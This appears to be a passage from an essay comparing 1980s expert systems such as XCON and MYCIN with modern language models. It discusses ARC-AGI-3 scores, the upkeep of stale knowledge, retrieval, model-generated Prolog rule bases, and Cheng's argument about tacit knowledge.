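The gap lends some support to the skeptics. The model was the same in both set-ups, so software held down the score on the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar earlier case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent officially and 38.3 percent when OpenAI turned on two settings. That is almost a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claims a tripling in its title, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

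But this software is very unlike a rule base, because it contains nothing about the games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses designed for the test but accepted general settings available to every customer. Engineers write such features once, and every task with a long history can benefit. The software also does not explain all the progress, since on the standard harness alone the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra.

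ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also provide feedback, so a player with a wrong theory gets stuck and can try something else, whereas MYCIN's advice on the cholera patient came with no sign that anything was wrong. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says the key unknown is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems in open-ended work, where answers are hard to verify. Astra's scores are strong evidence against the old complaint that programs fail outside the cases their builders had in mind, but much weaker evidence about unnoticed errors, which did the most harm in expert systems.

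### Out-of-date models

The maintenance burden remains in a different form. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) gives an example from May 2025, when a language model's answer described Pope Francis as alive about two weeks after his death. The model's training text was older than the event, and the answer included no warning. XCON would have failed in a similar way if nobody had added a new component to its database.

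The builders can update a language model by retraining it on newer text. This takes computing power, and they don't have to search thousands of rules for the ones a change affects. But they can't look up an outdated fact and correct it, and because training adjusts all the model's numbers together, it may change answers on other subjects. They therefore have to test the whole model again.

Retrieval avoids much of this. When a question arrives, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. If the bakery switches to a yeast that tolerates water at 55 °C, somebody replaces the supplier's data sheet. The bakery still has to keep its documents current, and the model may sometimes follow its training instead of the new sheet. With retrieval, Digital's engineers could have described new circuit boards in ordinary language, probably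 in documents the company needed anyway.

Some maintenance concerns how people organise information, and better documents don't remove it. Chaudhri and colleagues give the example of a film that starts as a novel and becomes a screenplay, a cinema release and a streaming title in several languages. A search engine has to connect these versions over many years, and people still design the categories it needs to do so. Chaudhri and colleagues also expect people to keep checking any deployed model, because the questions users ask change over time.

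### Rule bases written by models

Language models can also take over part of the knowledge engineer's job. Garrido-Merchán and Puente built a program that starts from a topic, such as the writer H. P. Lovecraft, and asks a model for related concepts and the relationships between them. It repeats this for each new concept up to a chosen depth and converts the answers into Prolog facts. An expert then checks the facts and corrects any mistakes.

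Garrido-Merchán and Puente checked 250 facts and found 248 of them (99.2 percent) correct. With so small a sample, they conclude only that the true rate is probably above 90.6 percent. The models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, were already old by 2026. But the test was easier than building XCON. Some entries only record that two concepts are related, which is seldom false, and the score does not show whether the program left out something important. Checking facts one at a time also would not reveal how thousands of rules interact, which was the expensive part at Digital.

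Models can also help repair rule bases. Chaudhri and colleagues describe systems that translate documents into formal statements, test claims against them, and suggest changes when a check fails. They think a model could also interview experts or help newcomers contribute to a large knowledge base. They give no measurements of the labour saved. They insist that people must review the results, because only someone who understands the subject can tell whether a formal statement has the same meaning as its source.

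In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played games. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program for finding a route, then added others for combat and for guards that moved. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs were explicit rules for a narrow subject, and Astra wrote and corrected them without a knowledge engineer. This worked because every mistake showed up in the game within a few moves, whereas with thyroid reports a pathologist would still have to notice the mistakes.

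### Was the bottleneck about tacit knowledge?

Experts cannot state all they know, as MYCIN's builders found, and Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that this is why expert systems failed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a set of rules people can read describes everything a language model does.
2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
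3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and what makes language models better is the part that nobody can write as rules.

If Cheng is right, neither more knowledge engineers nor faster rule machines could have saved expert systems, while learning from examples could succeed without anyone putting the knowledge into words. That would support the forecasters' case, because the old bottleneck would have come from writing rules, not from software in general.

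Step 3 is the weak point. History shows only that the expert systems people actually built were weaker than language models, but the argument requires this to be true of every possible set of readable rules. Astra's programs for the maze game are a small example of a model's ability turning into readable rules.

Cheng also argues more directly, using an old Chinese story in which a cook carves an ox perfectly by adjusting his wrist, blade and force together. Each adjustment depends on all the others, so Cheng thinks separate if-then rules could never capture the skill. The sociologist Harry Collins disagrees about bodily skills of this kind. He thinks physics can fully explain riding a bicycle, but people can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation. Physicists do write equations for quantities that all affect one another. Rules could approximate these equations, but ten conditions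 with ten levels each have ten billion combinations, far too many for a knowledge engineer to write rules for. The obstacle is therefore one of quantity, though Cheng denies this.

Explicit knowledge also has defenders. King (2026) argues in the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that automated science needs to combine neural learning with logic, mathematics and formal records. King helped build a robot that planned and ran its own experiments on yeast.

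The history of expert systems offers a stronger objection to Cheng. Project Halo and MATIAS, the Finnish bank's loan program, both started from written documents, so very little of their knowledge was tacit. Both still took a lot of work, much of it spent translating clear prose into a formal language and anticipating how a program would use it. Language models removed most of that work by learning from the prose itself. Knowledge that nobody has written down is still expensive, and laboratories now pay doctors and lawyers by the hour for it.
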